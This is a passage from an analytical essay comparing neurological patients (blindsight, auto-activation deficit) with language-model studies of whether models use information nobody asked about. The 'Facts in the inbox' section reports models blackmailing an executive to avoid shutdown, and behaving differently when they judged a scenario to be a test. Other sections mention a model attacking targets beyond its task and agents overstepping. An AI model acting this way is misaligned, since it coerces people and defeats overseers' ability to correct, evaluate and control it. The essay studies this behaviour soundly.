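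Information can be in the J-space and still make no visible difference. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. Right after this opening, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. Yet Claude went on to argue for the imposed option in 88 percent of cases and ended its reply in another 11 percent. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the imposed opening was instead a factual error or gave someone else a preference they obviously wouldn't have, Claude argued for it only 3 percent of the time.

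The blindsight criterion would be a poor test of access if it required unprompted behaviour, because people keep quiet about things they know. The unvoiced objection would fail that test, but so would a dinner guest who sees that the stove is on and says nothing because the host has just turned it on to make coffee. She does not have blindsight for the stove, since she would mention it, plan around it, or take care not to mention it if she had a reason.

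On the flexible-use view, information can be available even if the system never acts on it, as long as the system would use it in many different ways if the occasion arose. Information that the system would never use on any occasion is not meaningfully available. The evidence about Claude's unvoiced "BUT" is incomplete. Other experiments show that Claude can often report what researchers put into its J-space, but in this experiment the researchers did not then ask Claude whether it had an objection.

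The line count is a harder case. While the model is only continuing a text, it uses the count to decide where the line ends and, as far as the lens can show, for nothing else. The model can give the number as soon as someone asks, whereas a blindsight patient would have to guess. But before then, the model could not bring up the count for reasons of its own.

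## What human cases show about starting an action and using information

If the flexible-use view is right, a person could use information for almost any purpose and still be unable to start an action on their own. Some people with damage deep in the brain come close to this. They sit in silence for hours but answer sensibly when asked a question, and one of them could play bridge at a high level. If conscious use of information required an endogenous trigger, we would not expect to see it in these people.

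### Patients who wait for a prompt

*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who have largely lost the ability to start actions, thoughts and feelings on their own, but who respond normally to outside stimulation. The cause is damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and launch actions. Bernard Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) quotes several of their cases. A busy businessman suffered brain damage after a wasp sting and from then on did almost nothing all day, but he could still play good bridge when others got him started. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and explained that he was waiting for a light. A third stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, until his son told him to move.

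The man with the mower presumably knew what a mower was for and what he had come to do. He learned nothing new about mowing from his son's remark, but it was enough to get him started.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he lost interest in nearly everything. He could sit facing his neurologist without moving or speaking until the first question, then answer it briefly and well. In seven years of appointments, he never began the conversation. When the neurologist asked what had been on his mind during the silence, he always gave much the same answer: "I'm just thinking of nothing, no idea, no question, no thought at all."

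In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) studied 13 people with the syndrome. Six described a complete mental blank while awake, and one a partial blank. When the researchers woke them during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, four of the 13 reported that something had been going through their minds, compared with 92 percent of healthy volunteers. Two of those four had a blank mind by day. Their dreams were short and plain but arose without prompting, so even these patients still had some spontaneous mental activity.

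### Damage and test results

The damage is often small. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with normal intellect whose lesions lay mainly in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later found a similar pattern in eight patients. Scans of seven of them also showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the lesions seemed confined to the basal ganglia. The professor's strokes had damaged a different part of the basal ganglia, the head of the caudate nucleus. Habib proposes that these structures belong to a loop through the thalamus and frontal cortex that turns motivation into action, and that breaking it at any point on both sides of the brain can cause the syndrome.

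When someone else sets the task, many of these patients do well. The professor had an intact memory and scored highly on tests of intellect. His one clear failure was the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to infer the rule for sorting cards from feedback of "right" or "wrong". After 50 cards he had not found the first rule. He may have found the test so hard because, although every card is a prompt, the person has to come up with the ideas.

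The case of a patient known as LD lets us separate starting an activity from selecting information for it. He was 26 when his heart stopped after a heroin overdose, and he woke from a 15-day coma with no initiative and, he said, a completely empty mind. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports on three years of follow-up. In a delayed memory test at 15 months, he recalled only 5 words from a list on his own, while healthy people recall about 14. With cues from the examiner, his total rose to 14, close to the normal 15, so he had stored the words but needed outside help to find them.

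By three years his initiative had partly returned. He chose films to watch, shopped regularly and said he was dreaming again, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 percent. But he was no better at retrieving what he knew, and recalled 3 words from the word list without cues. Another of Habib's cases, a salesman with two small strokes in the thalamus, showed the opposite pattern. His problems with memory and reasoning cleared up within a year, but his inertia remained.

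One experiment shows that these patients can take in information without it affecting what they do. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. The two groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze a handle. In another task, they could win different sums depending on how hard they squeezed. The people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet the patients' skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, responded to the money as much as the other group's did. An observer who saw only how hard they squeezed might have concluded that they had not taken in the amounts.

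### Are they conscious when someone prompts them?

Medical Xpress (2013), reporting on the dream study, describes the patients as "fully conscious" even when idle, and says that when prompted they could often do arithmetic, sing a song or recall memories. They can also describe their own condition, and the businessman was surprised by his. Nothing in these reports suggests that the patients are unconscious while they answer, and their abilities amount to access consciousness in Block's sense.

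If that is right, a person can use information consciously on a given occasion without an internal trigger on that occasion. Otherwise, the professor would have used his knowledge unconsciously whenever his neurologist spoke first. Healthy people would also use their knowledge unconsciously when answering questions, which is absurd.

A defender of the trigger requirement could make a weaker claim, that a conscious system must have some activity of its own even if it does not start each act. The patients do not refute this. Unlike a language model, they have brains that stay active between questions. Some of them dream, and all of them acted on their own initiative for decades before they fell ill. The patients are therefore evidence against the idea that being prompted rules out access, but they can't show that a system with no spontaneous activity could be conscious.

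Prompted and unprompted behaviour also differ less clearly than the first reports implied. Laplane and Dubois wrote that outside stimulation can totally reverse the deficit, but Leu-Semenescu and colleagues call it partially reversible, and Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails. Some patients stop again as soon as the stimulation ends. Playing bridge shows what a patient can do with information, but it is a poor test of whether he could carry on alone, because each card played prompts the next player to respond.

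### The man in the corridor

People with auto-activation deficit can use information but rarely start acting on their own. The patient known as T.N. shows something like the reverse, since he used visual information that nobody had asked him about and that he did not know he had.

Two strokes, one on each side of the brain, left T.N. clinically blind across his whole visual field. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported that brain imaging found no working visual cortex. They then took him to a long corridor where they had placed barriers. According to Scientific American's *Blindsight*, they had to persuade him to walk along it without his white cane. Nobody asked him to look for anything, guess what was there or avoid it. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, they had told him the corridor was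 empty.

T.N. walked the length of the corridor without hitting anything. He squeezed between a wastepaper basket and the wall, and went round a camera tripod. De Gelder writes in *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, published in Scientific American, that T.N. did not know the obstacles were there or that he had made any special manoeuvres.

T.N. was asked to walk, but the request didn't mention the tripod, just as the request for a plainer paragraph didn't mention the mismatched deposits in the rental contract. His sidesteps were therefore an unrequested use of information, and they count against the claim that stimuli in the blind field never affect action unless someone asks about them. They don't quite contradict Marcel's remark about the glass of water, because the thirsty patient would have to start a new action in response to the glass, whereas T.N. only adjusted a walk he had already begun.

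The result also challenges the view that using information without being asked proves conscious access to it. If T.N. really was unaware of the obstacles, he avoided them using information that he could not report. As far as anyone could tell, he could not have used that information to warn the man behind him or to complain about the obstacles.

There are two objections to this. The first is that T.N. may have heard the obstacles, since some blind people navigate by echoes. Discover's *Blind man navigates an obstacle course using only blindsight* reports that sceptics wanted the researchers to block his hearing. The researchers answered that echoes work poorly for small objects, which he also avoided. That is a fair reply, but testing him with earplugs would have been better. The second objection, from Phillips, is that T.N. may have had a faint visual impression that he did not count as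 seeing. As with G.Y., his denial of awareness does not settle the matter.

### Helen

*Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974), a predecessor of the corridor experiment, reported on Helen, a rhesus monkey. Surgeons had removed almost all of her primary visual cortex. Over the eight years Humphrey studied her, she regained an effective but limited ability to guide her behaviour by sight. She could find her way around but could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey concluded that she had permanently lost "focal vision", which is used to identify things, but had kept "ambient vision", which is used to move among them.

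Nobody could tell Helen to guess, or tell her that a room was empty. When she steered round something, she was not following a spoken request, so in that respect she is a better example of unasked action than T.N. But training can prompt an action much as a request does, and during eight years of intensive study people had many chances to encourage her to use what sight she had. Humphrey says that her ambient vision was "initially unexpressed", so for a time an observer who waited for her to show this ability would have missed it. She also could not say whether she was aware of anything, so we can't tell from her case whether unrequested use of visual information occurs without awareness.

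### Pressing a button whenever you like

Laboratory studies of voluntary movement seem to show healthy people acting from an internal trigger, which the patients lack. In a typical experiment, volunteers sit still and press a button whenever they feel like it. In the second or so before each press, scalp electrodes record a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. Researchers traditionally interpreted it as the brain preparing the movement.

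Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation in 2012. In their model, a level of brain activity x drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. The model is a leaky stochastic accumulator, in which x changes over each short time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a steady upward push on x, and k is the leak, which pulls x back more strongly the higher x gets. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and c sets the size of the noise. Movement begins when x reaches the threshold β.

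An example with easy arithmetic uses I = 0.1, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.3, with time in seconds. Without noise, x would climb to I/k = 0.2 and stay there, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.2 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is one standard deviation above 0.2, so x will reach it soon, at a time nobody could predict from the push alone.

In the model, the slow build-up comes from how researchers average their recordings. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and look at the stretch before it. Each stretch ends with x reaching the threshold, so x rises on average towards the end, even if no preparation was happening early on.

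The model also predicts that if a sound signals the person to press at once, at a time they can't foresee, they will respond faster when x happens to be near the threshold already. The slow build-up should therefore appear before the fast responses and begin before the sound. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) reports that a second experiment confirmed this. The review also cites a finding that the readiness potential precedes decisions that involve no movement, which fits the idea that it is not a plan for moving a particular finger.

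The equation treats each random number as unrelated to the last. Schurger (2018) later pointed out, in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, that noise in the brain is correlated over time, so a high value tends to follow another high value. He therefore examined how the model behaves with correlated noise.

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, raise a more serious difficulty. Their volunteers waited for a target to appear on a screen and could skip ahead whenever they chose. In other trials, the experimenters told them when to skip. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before self-chosen skips than before instructed ones. Pure drift would not obviously produce this pattern, which suggests that a consistent process precedes a chosen action. The accumulator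 can reproduce the pattern if the noise shrinks before the movement, but that shrinkage would itself need an explanation.

### The instruction that came first

The experimenters had told these volunteers which button to press and to press it whenever they liked. The goal and the action came from the experimenters, and the volunteers chose only the timing.

*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018) says that ongoing fluctuations and a "perceived imperative to act" together govern when the person moves. The model's steady push, I, can represent that imperative. If I is set to zero in the example above, x fluctuates around 0 instead of 0.2, and the threshold is three standard deviations away. If the model ran without stopping, x would then spend about 0.1 percent of the time above the threshold, compared with about 16 percent before. In this example, noise determines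 when the person moves, but the instruction is most of the reason that they move at all.

The agents on Moltbook also act under a standing instruction, and *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* cites this as a reason to deny that they initiate anything. By that standard, the movements that neuroscientists call self-initiated would not qualify either. This could mean that the standard is too strict or that the neuroscientists' label is too generous, and both conclusions have some merit. Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment shows little initiative, but mainly because the person has no reason to press it now rather than later, not because they were instructed earlier.

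The button press also shows that an endogenous trigger is not enough for conscious use of information. The volunteers are conscious and usually report deciding to move, but the threshold crossing does not involve using any fact to guide what they do. A programmer could put the same equation into a scaffold and have it call a language model whenever x reached β. The calls would come at irregular times, from a cause inside the agent, but the model would be no better able to use its context than under an ordinary heartbeat.

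### The cases side by side

| Case | What started the activity | Was the information requested? | Did the person report awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with auto-activation deficit, answering | Someone's question | Yes | Yes, though some say their mind was empty before it |
| D.B. in a forced-choice test | The experimenter's question | Yes | No, only a "feeling" about the figure |
| T.N. in the corridor | A request to walk | No, nobody mentioned the obstacles | No |
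| Helen finding her way | No spoken request, but years of contact with researchers | Not in words | She could not report |
| Volunteer pressing a button | Internal fluctuation, after an instruction to press at will | The task needed none beyond the instruction | Yes, of deciding to move |

The rows about patients are based on very few people. The studies of auto-activation deficit described here each had between one and 13 patients, whose brain damage had causes including carbon monoxide poisoning, strokes and cardiac arrest. Riveros and colleagues acknowledge that LD's diffuse injury limits what his case can show about particular structures. Treatment results also vary. A drug that raises dopamine did not help LD, but *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports that dopamine treatment restored another patient's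 responsiveness to rewards. De Gelder told The Scientist in *Blind man aces obstacle course* that T.N. was the only known patient with his kind of damage.

Doctors also tend to write up their most striking patients, so we can't tell from these reports how often people with such damage keep their intellect or lose their inner speech. Frequency matters less for the claim that conscious use always needs an endogenous trigger, because a single clear exception would refute it. The professor looks like such an exception, and his neurologist had seven years to notice any evidence to the contrary. The argument from T.N. is less secure because it depends on his having been unaware of the obstacles, and the main evidence for that is what he said after the walk.

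## Whether models use information that no one asked about

T.N. stepped around a tripod that nobody had mentioned. Researchers look for something similar in a language model by giving it a task and leaving useful information in its context that the request doesn't mention. These tests measure whether a model that is already running uses that information, not what starts it running.

Models fail some of these tests in ways that somewhat resemble blindsight. In other tests, they act on facts nobody mentioned so readily that people wish they hadn't.

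### Mistakes that models correct only for other people

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". One model explained at length that 1 + 1 is 2 when the error came from the user, but ended its reply without correcting the error when it was in its own reply.

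A model that didn't know the right answer would fail in both versions, so the difference between them shows how often a model has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. Tsui calls this the blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases when the error is the user's and in 20 percent when the error is its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent.

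The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step school mathematics. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic or where the error is.

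Like blindsight patients, the models have a capacity that shows only when someone else prompts them to use it. But patients who guess correctly still say they saw nothing, whereas after "Wait" a model can state the error, correct it and continue from the right figure. "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong, because in ordinary writing it usually comes before a second thought.

Training seems to be the cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hold on" in the texts that developers use to fine-tune models. The typical example contained none in five common collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76 percent. The model improved on math problems even though over 98 percent of the examples were about other subjects, so it had probably learned a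 general habit of rechecking.

Models trained to reason at length have little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from planted errors in 4.5 percent of cases with reasoning off, 79.3 percent with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4 percent with reasoning on. Several reasoning models most often respond to an error in their own text with a word like "Wait". They produce through the token loop the prompt that Tsui had to supply to the older models. This is a modest real example of the self-prompting that Block imagined.

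The 64.5 percent figure does not measure how often models overlook mistakes they could fix, because Tsui planted the errors. Tsui also took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes a story in which a shopper called Mary picks up a can of Pringles and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. The researchers ask a model whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The last two answers depend on what Mary knows, but neither question mentions it.

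The test has 1,147 such stories. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50 percent. These are the scores of four of the 21 models, in percent:

| Model | Says what the person knows | Predicts what the person will do | Judges what the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
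| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3 percent is far worse than guessing. It called reasonable behaviour unreasonable in about 85 percent of the stories, presumably because it had read about the mould and judged Mary as if she knew too. The blindsight patient had a similar problem in the exclusion task, where he could not set aside a signal that biased his answer.

Reminding the models of their own earlier answer about what Mary knew raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for judgements from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, but GPT-4o's only to 42.2 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left both below 40 percent. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" this, would keep away, although nothing in the story suggests that the neighbour knew or suspected anything.

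More recent work shows that the gap persists in small models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models on the same stories. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the person knew in 99.4 percent of cases but correctly predicted the person's behaviour in only 28.9 percent. With a reminder, it predicted behaviour correctly in 63.2 percent. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1 percent for knowledge and 38.5 percent for behaviour with a model of the same name, so the size of the gap probably depends partly on how researchers pose the questions and score the answers.

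Built-in reasoning closes the gap Tsui found, but it is less clear whether it closes this one. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did best in Gu and colleagues' test, but GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did no better than Claude 3 Opus at predicting behaviour. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason more lowered their scores on tasks about other people's beliefs. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Saxena and colleagues tested a leading model from 2026.

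The comparison with blindsight is awkward here because the pattern is nearly the reverse. GPT-4o can report that Mary doesn't know about the mould but often fails to use this when judging what she does, whereas D.B. could use the direction of a line to make a choice but could not report it. A closer match is the group of patients whose skin responded to the sums of money on offer but who did not squeeze harder for larger ones. Still, both patterns count against flexible use, which requires that the same information can serve many purposes. But the model may work out what Mary knows only when someone asks about it, in which case the information was never available for the other two questions.

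### The solution in the folder

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to Marcel's glass of water. The researchers took three sets of tasks for agents and put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. For command-line and programming tasks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages, the agent could get it through an extra command, described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

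| Type of task | Runs in which agents came across the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Programming | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps | More than 90% | At most 6.3% |

In the app tasks, GLM-4.7 called the command in 0.3 percent of attempts, although the help text appeared every time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called it in 0.5 percent at its highest reasoning setting and never at the two lower ones.

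Engländer and colleagues checked several explanations for why agents did not use solutions they had seen. The agents were able to use the solution, since gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 percent of command-line runs when prompted to find the file and run it. They also did not seem to suspect a trap. A second model reviewed what the agents wrote each time they saw a solution they never used, and found no case in which an agent described the solution as untrustworthy. At most 4.9 percent of these runs contained a stated preference for solving the task independently. In the programming tasks, more than 96 percent did not mention the solution at all. Renaming the file to SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md made no difference.

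Use of the file rose from 37 to 53 percent when the researchers inserted a general message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant. More reasoning also helped with command-line tasks, where gpt-oss-120b used the file in 11 percent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 percent at its highest, but it made almost no difference in the app tasks.

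Like the thirsty patient, these agents have a goal and can act, but they don't use the thing that would serve the goal. The evidence is also better than Marcel's sentence about the glass, because the researchers ran the controls. However, the patient says he sees nothing on his left, whereas the help text stays in the agent's context, and the agent could very likely quote it if asked. The agent is more like a person looking for a pen who reads a note saying where the pens are but doesn't act on it. One agent even listed "solution" among the available apps before looking up the phone commands.

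The failure also varies from one attempt to the next, at least in command-line tasks. Over ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b used the file at least once in 82.5 percent of the tasks.

In the command-line tests, the prompt included an instruction to investigate all the files the agents discovered, so opening solution.sh was not strictly unrequested. With a plainer prompt that lacked this advice, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 23 percent of runs. Some of the apparent lack of initiative was therefore a failure to follow instructions.

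### Needs that users do not state

A different kind of test measures whether a model will raise something useful that the user has only implied. In an example from *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading the hatchback after work the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

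Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in 198 conversations. A separate model wrote the marking criteria for each reply in advance, and the tested models saw only the conversation. When a single detail implied a need, the best model picked up on it in 72.9 percent of cases. When models had to combine several details, the best score was 75.4 percent. But once the user had signalled that the task was over, GPT-5.5 led with only 37.2 percent, and 14 of the 16 models scored below 20 percent. In most of the failures that the researchers classified, the model either closed with a pleasantry or repeated work it had already done.

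Harfi and colleagues call this last failure "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria and had it answer again, human raters preferred the new answer in 80 percent of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference. This makes the claim plausible, but the criteria described what a good reply to that particular conversation would do, so they narrowed the search much as "vertical or horizontal?" does for a patient. The model may have been unable to pick out the useful detail without them.

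Scoring is also difficult because people disagree about which unrequested remarks are useful. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and marked the answers. GPT-5.5's lead in the final part of the conversation was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, but 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could search for a problem nobody had specified, identify it and then resolve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score, 40 percent.

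A year later, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in newer models. Its agents monitored events in simulated email, calendar, chat and payment apps. For example, a trip might be coming up and the necessary supplies missing. The agents could search databases and files before deciding whether to act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted 72.88 percent of the responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 69.75 percent of those from Claude Opus 5.5.

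In 61.2 percent of the rejected responses, the agent had stepped in too early or done too much. Annotators found that the agent had wrongly done nothing in fewer than 3 percent of all responses. An assistant like this tends to intervene too much rather than too little.

The models' tasks may help explain why the two results differ. Pei and colleagues' agents had to return one action or none at every checkpoint, which gave them repeated occasions to look for a reason to act. In Harfi and colleagues' conversations, the user had just said that the work was finished. The models and the scoring also differed, so these studies can't show that models became more forthcoming between May and October 2026.

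A high rate of intervention can also be misleading, because a system that comments on everything will sometimes comment on the right thing. Qwen3.8-27B never failed to intervene when it should have, but it did nothing in only 0.4 percent of its responses, and the annotators accepted just 55 percent of its interventions.

### Facts in the inbox

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports a well-known case of models using information that no one asked about. In a blackmail test, 16 models were each given control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. No instruction told the models to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

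This required a model to connect two facts from different messages and apply them to a purpose that neither message mentioned. Ordinary blindsight patients are not known to do anything comparable with information from their blind field. The result is good evidence, then, that models can combine information flexibly without being asked.

The experiment by Lynch and colleagues is weaker evidence about how models select information because, as they acknowledged, they had placed the important facts close together and left the models few other options. When a short set of emails reveals a man's affair next to a threat from him, the affair has an obvious use in the scenario. A harder test would put the affair among ten thousand routine messages.

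Models sometimes treat this artificial quality as information too. In Gurnee and colleagues' version of the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked, unasked, that this was probably a test, and that judgement seems to have influenced what it did. Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Because they asked Opus 4 to make that judgement, only Sonnet 4.5's remarks count as unrequested use.

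Such remarks are easier to explain than a warning about a deposit. A contrived scenario has many features that suggest it is a test, so the model doesn't have to find one fact among hundreds. Developers also run many tests of this kind, and descriptions of them may end up in the training data for later models.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of whether a model uses information that no one asked about must meet at least three conditions. The model must be able to report the information when asked, or a failure may only show that it never had the information. The task must not hint at the information, or a success may be a response to the hint. Using the information must also help, or the model might be right not to use it.

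| Study | Could the model use the information when prompted? | Did the task point to it? | Would using it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui | Yes, it corrected the same error for a user | No, until the word "Wait" | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | It could nearly always report it | Indirectly, since the right answer depended on it | Yes |
| Engländer and colleagues | Yes, in 95% of command-line runs | Partly, since one prompt said to investigate all files | Yes, it solved the task |
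| Harfi and colleagues | Probably, but the criteria gave a lot away | Only through a passing detail | Usually, according to human raters |
| Pei and colleagues | They did not test this separately | The agent had to decide whether to act | Only at the right time and in the right measure |

Unprompted reporting is easier to check in a model than in a patient. Asking D.B. about his left side changes what he does next, and nobody can return him to the moment before the question. With a model, a researcher can copy the whole context at any point, ask "Do the two deposit figures match?" in one copy, and let the other continue without the question. If only the first copy identifies the mismatch, the model was able to find it when asked but did not bring it up on its own.

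That still wouldn't show that the second copy had registered the mismatch, because the question may have caused the model to compare the figures for the first time, just as asking about the length of a line brought the count into the J-space. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) similarly could not determine whether models that failed at a task without admitting it had missed their error or recognised it. Reading the model's internal state before anyone asks may help, since it can reveal things like the "BUT" that Claude never voiced.

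A fair test also needs a version in which the information is harmless. If a model warns about the deposit even when the contract's two figures match, its warnings when they differ prove very little. Pei and colleagues' annotators rejected premature help, which shows why this matters. The test measures the difference between the two warning rates. A model is using the figures if it warns in 60 percent of contracts with a mismatch and 5 percent of those without, but not if it warns in 60 percent of both.

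### Whether training to be helpful is a request

A sceptic could say that someone did request all of this, though the request was broad and unspoken. On this view, a model that mentions the deposit is doing what its developers asked of it months earlier, when they trained it to be helpful. The user who pastes in a contract presumably wants to hear about expensive mistakes as well.

This argument is flawed because it applies equally to people. The dinner guest's parents may have taught her to look out for others, and the host would want to hear about the stove. If a general wish for help counts as a request, then almost every considerate act is requested, and only the thirsty man shows initiative.

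It is more useful to ask how much the request specifies. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assistance from household robots, according to what information the robot has. At the lowest level, it has information about both the goal and how the person will act. At the middle level, it has only the goal. At the highest, it has neither and must infer what the person needs from the present situation and past interactions. Even then, the robot's general aim comes from whoever built it to serve that person. But an aim as general as being useful doesn't specify, for example, fetching an umbrella, so the robot still has to infer that the person needs one.

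The same distinction applies to the contract. "Be helpful" does not direct the model to page four. An instruction to check every figure in the contract comes much closer, and "compare the two deposits" tells the model exactly which information to use. Training can also be narrow or broad. If developers had shown the model thousands of contracts with mismatched deposits, its warning would be a practised response, a little like T.N. stepping round an obstacle. The warning would be stronger evidence that the model had worked out for itself what mattered if it had seen no such contracts in training.

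Tsui's small model, trained mostly on non-mathematical examples, learned to correct errors in mathematics, which suggests a broad habit. Engländer and colleagues found less transfer between tasks. Agents trained on one type of task used planted solutions in that type more often than agents trained on a structurally different type did. The researchers also tried three kinds of training intended to make agents use what they came across, but none made them do so more often. If general training for helpfulness amounted to a request to use anything relevant, the agents did not follow it in most runs.

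The sceptic's argument is weakest where models do things that their developers try to prevent, such as blackmailing executives. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards off, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. People still set the overall goal in such tests, and the scenario may strongly suggest the means, but asking a model to pursue a goal is not the same as asking for everything it might do to achieve it.

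## What agents do when they are given no task

The agents in those tests all had a task, so whatever they noticed could serve a purpose that someone else had set. A few researchers have instead started an agent, told it that it has no task, and recorded what it does. Because no request narrows the choice, these experiments can show what information the agent picks out and whether it acts on that information. They can't show an agent starting on its own, because software still has to call the model.

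### Ten cycles alone

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of 2025 in a continuous loop. In each cycle, the model could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. The model's final text from one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran each model three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each.

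The standing instructions told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. All 18 agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, worked on algorithms modelled on ants, which find short routes by following one another's scent trails. It proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four faults.

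In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, and decided to predict types of action in future.

In the other seven runs, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature. One Claude Opus 4.1 agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. Just after the operator mentioned being mortal, the agent concluded that having few cycles left gave each one more meaning.

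The pattern depended strongly on the model. GPT-5 and o3 pursued projects in every run, Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run, and only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. Szeider did only three runs per model and used low sampling temperatures, which make repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, since Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and varied the most.

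Szeider warns against reading self-awareness into the results and thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation. All six models learned from human writing, so the differences between them presumably come from something else, such as later training. The set-up also favoured introspection, because the instructions described a "task-free agent" that exists in cycles and the agent had very little else to read. Agents may have written about their own existence only because they had almost no other subject.

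The operator's replies also complicate the results, because they can introduce a subject, as the remark about mortality did. A better test of what an agent chooses to work on would give it plenty of material without anyone to talk to.

### An office where nothing happens

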